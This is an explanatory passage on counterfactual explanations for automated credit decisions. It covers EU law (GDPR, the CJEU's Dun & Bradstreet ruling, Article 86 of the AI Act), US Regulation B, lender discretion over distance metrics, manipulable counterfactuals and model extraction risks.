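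If the same algorithm makes the new decision, the applicant can use a counterfactual to see how large a correction must be to change the outcome. If a loan officer decides without the algorithm, its threshold doesn't matter, and the applicant would do better to explain why they are likely to repay. Wachter and colleagues found it unclear which procedure would prevail. They add that if a human makes the new decision, even with the algorithm's help, the applicant loses the special safeguards for automated decisions.

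### Changing one's situation

An applicant can be refused even when the record is accurate and the rule is lawful, and a challenge may not be worth making. The applicant then needs to know what to change before applying again. The distance should measure how much effort the changes would take for that applicant, and the search should hold fixed anything the applicant can't change.

Links between features can change which advice is nearest. As in the earlier example, suppose people save 30% of their salary, so a $1 raise adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the score instead of 1. Suppose also that an applicant finds saving an extra $1 from existing income as hard as getting a $4 raise. For the same effort, saving adds 5 to the score, while the raise adds 4 if the lender ignores the link and 10 if the lender includes it. Including the link therefore changes the L1-nearest advice from "save $5,000" to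 "get a raise of $10,000".

For a linear model, the fix is to measure distance over actions instead of features. If one unit of action k changes each feature j by B_jk, the action's weight is

w₁B₁k + w₂B₂k + … + w_nB_nk.

The closed forms for L1 and L2 then work as before, with actions in place of features. Using them still requires estimating the numbers B_jk, which takes the causal knowledge that Wachter and colleagues hoped to avoid.

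Retraining the model can make a counterfactual's advice out of date. As a remedy, Wachter and colleagues mention freezing the model for each individual, so that the lender judges a new application with the same model it used to refuse the first one. A lender may be reluctant to do this for long if the old model predicts defaults badly.

### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people access to their data and to "meaningful information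 about the logic involved" in such decisions.

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues read Article 15 of the GDPR as requiring only a general description of the system. They believed the GDPR gave people no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision, and they proposed counterfactuals as a way for companies to do more than the law required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union read the law more generously in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

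An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result it reached. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula on its own doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The explanation is meant to let people use their right to contest the decision.

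The judgment also discusses counterfactuals, though not by that name. For profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find that telling her the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result is sufficiently transparent and intelligible. The press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly states that such information "could in particular be appropriate". The judgment therefore permits a counterfactual explanation but doesn't require one, and it doesn't specify which variation the company should describe.

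A single nearest counterfactual may not be enough, because the Court of Justice of the European Union also requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the company used. "You would have got the loan with $5,000 more in the bank" doesn't show that the model used salary or district as well. A safer explanation would list the data used and give several counterfactuals. People can check whether the data are accurate by using their separate right under Article 15 to see the data.

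Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part. Systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body.

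The date on which Article 86 starts to apply is not entirely clear. Most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date for this article. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. It didn't amend Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations outside the amendments keep their original dates.

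Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it may have little effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. The European Parliament and Council also kept an exemption for older systems. Read literally, the exemption keeps a credit model that a bank puts into service before December 2027 outside the Act's high-risk regime, including Article 86, until the bank significantly changes the model's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

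The European consumer organisation BEUC argues, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively, though the article itself doesn't mention contesting them. For now, the GDPR is the firmer basis for contesting credit decisions that a computer makes alone.

### Principal reasons in the United States

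In the United States, Regulation B has long required lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. A reason can be as short as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which names a feature but doesn't give a counterfactual value, in this case the income that would have been enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B, as of 2025, describes how a lender that uses a credit score can choose the reasons it gives for an adverse decision. The lender can name the features on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or below the average for all applicants. It may also use other methods that give substantially similar results.

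For a linear model, this ranks features by

w_j × (average value of feature j − applicant's value).

L1 distance ranks features by scaled weight and ignores how unusual the applicant's values are. In the original loan model, suppose that people who barely qualify have an average salary of $110,000 and an average balance of $23,500. The applicant scores 35,000 points below them on salary and 7,500 points above them on balance. A notice based on these differences would give salary as the reason, but the nearest counterfactual under L1 distance in unscaled dollars increases the balance.

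Neither the EU rules nor Regulation B requires the nearest counterfactual or prescribes a distance such as L1 or L2, so a lender whose network is too large for an exact solver can still comply. Artelt and colleagues nevertheless advise regulators and companies to consider carefully whether approximate methods are compatible with the rules. One problem is that a lender might promise "the smallest change" in a letter when its search can't guarantee it.

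### Who chooses the reason

The law does not specify which distance to use, so the lender chooses it. In the work discussed earlier, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan warned that explanations that highlight a few features give decision makers largely unchecked power over what to reveal.

For a linear model, the L1-nearest counterfactual changes the feature with the largest s_j|w_j|, where s_j is the scale that the lender divides by. If the features have no limits, the lender can therefore make any feature with a nonzero weight the stated reason by giving it a large enough scale. In the district example, counting a move as 0.4 instead of 1 would make the district the L1-nearest reason. L2 gives the lender slightly less freedom because the L2-nearest counterfactual changes every unrestricted numeric feature with a nonzero weight, but the lender can still make some of the changes too small to notice.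 Under either distance, the lender can also keep a feature out of the explanation by declaring it fixed.

Each of these explanations correctly describes a change that would have reversed the decision, so checking that a counterfactual is valid doesn't reveal why the lender chose it. A lender worried about a discrimination claim, for example, has a reason to prefer the explanation about savings.

Barocas and colleagues also point out that the lender needs to know more about an applicant's life to choose a reason the applicant can act on. An explanation meant to respect people's autonomy may therefore require them to give up more privacy.

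A lender could design its model to produce misleading explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained models that looked fair to an auditor because standard gradient searches found counterfactuals at similar distances for two groups. After a slight change to the input, the same searches found much closer counterfactuals for the favoured group, in some cases at one-twentieth of the distance.

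This attack exploits approximate search. The triangle inequality implies that moving a query by η changes the distance to its true nearest counterfactual by at most η. Suppose an auditor's search reports a distance of 2, then reports 0.1 after the query moves by 0.1. The true distance from the original query was at most 0.2, so the first search missed a much nearer counterfactual. An exact solver would have found it, so exact search is more valuable to an auditor than to most applicants.

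The lender could limit its own discretion by publishing the distance, the scales and the list of fixed features before anyone applies, which would stop it from choosing a convenient reason for each case. Anyone able to query the model could then try to disprove a claim that a counterfactual is the nearest by finding a closer one. Confirming the claim is harder and generally requires the model itself and an exact method.

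Another remedy is to give several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues recommend this partly because a single counterfactual may rest on facts that are correct and unchangeable, even though other data could be amended. However, the lender still decides which ones to show. Applicants would have more control if they could test their own changes, and in the district example one test would expose the penalty.

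### What counterfactuals reveal about the model

Counterfactuals that a lender discloses can help someone copy its model. For a linear model, one L2-nearest counterfactual is enough to recover the decision boundary, because the changes in its features are proportional to the weights. An L1-nearest counterfactual mainly reveals which feature has the largest weight.

In their February 2026 work on model extraction, Otto and colleagues also cover robust counterfactuals, which leave a safety margin beyond the boundary. These numbers of queries are enough to recover a linear model with p features exactly:

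| Type of counterfactual | L2 and other smooth norms | Norms such as L1 and L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 1 | p + 1 |
| Robust | 1, plus 1 ordinary decision | p + 1, plus p + 1 ordinary decisions |

These figures assume that every feature can take any value. Real credit data has categorical features and features with limited ranges, which would make extraction harder. But the results also cover logistic regression, the simplest case to copy. Otto and colleagues note that banks often face restrictions on using nonlinear models, so this case is common.

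Publishing the distance limits the lender's discretion, but it also makes the model easier to copy. With salary scaled by $20,000 and balance by $10,000, the L2-nearest counterfactual adds about $3,450 to the salary and $4,310 to the balance. Someone who assumes plain L2 would infer that a dollar of salary has 80% of the weight of a dollar of balance. Someone who knows the scales can divide each change by the square of its scale and get the correct figure, 20%. Keeping the distance secret doesn't protect the model for long, because every nearest counterfactual lies on the boundary. In a model with two numeric features, two different boundary points are enough to draw the line, whatever distance produced them.

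People can also learn about a linear model from explanations they never requested. Otto and colleagues work out which other decisions follow from a set of known ones. For example, suppose one applicant learns that a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $30,000 would be enough, and another was refused with $90,000 and $20,000. Going from the refused combination to the sufficient one lowers the salary by $15,000 and raises the balance by $10,000. Repeating that change gives $60,000 and $40,000. The model must approve this combination too, because the first change raised the score and, in a linear model, repeating it raises the score by the same amount.

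Information that the lender sees as a leak can be evidence for someone challenging the rule. In the district example, suppose two refused applicants both earn $75,000. Under the L1 explanation, the applicant inside the district would need $30,000 in the bank, and the one outside would need $24,000. Neither letter mentions the district, but by comparing them the applicants can see that the bank treats two people with the same salary differently, which gives them a reason to ask what else the model uses.

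A counterfactual can also reveal another customer's data if the method returns a real past case, as FACE does. A lender that used such a method would be sending one customer's financial details to another. Otto and colleagues cite research on the privacy problems this creates. Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual doesn't need to disclose anyone else's data, which is true when a solver constructs the point.

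A lender can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR rules out a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret, or wants to protect other people's data, must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then balances the competing interests in each case. An authority that obtained a network's weights this way could run an exact solver with its own choice of distance and test any feature the lender had left out.
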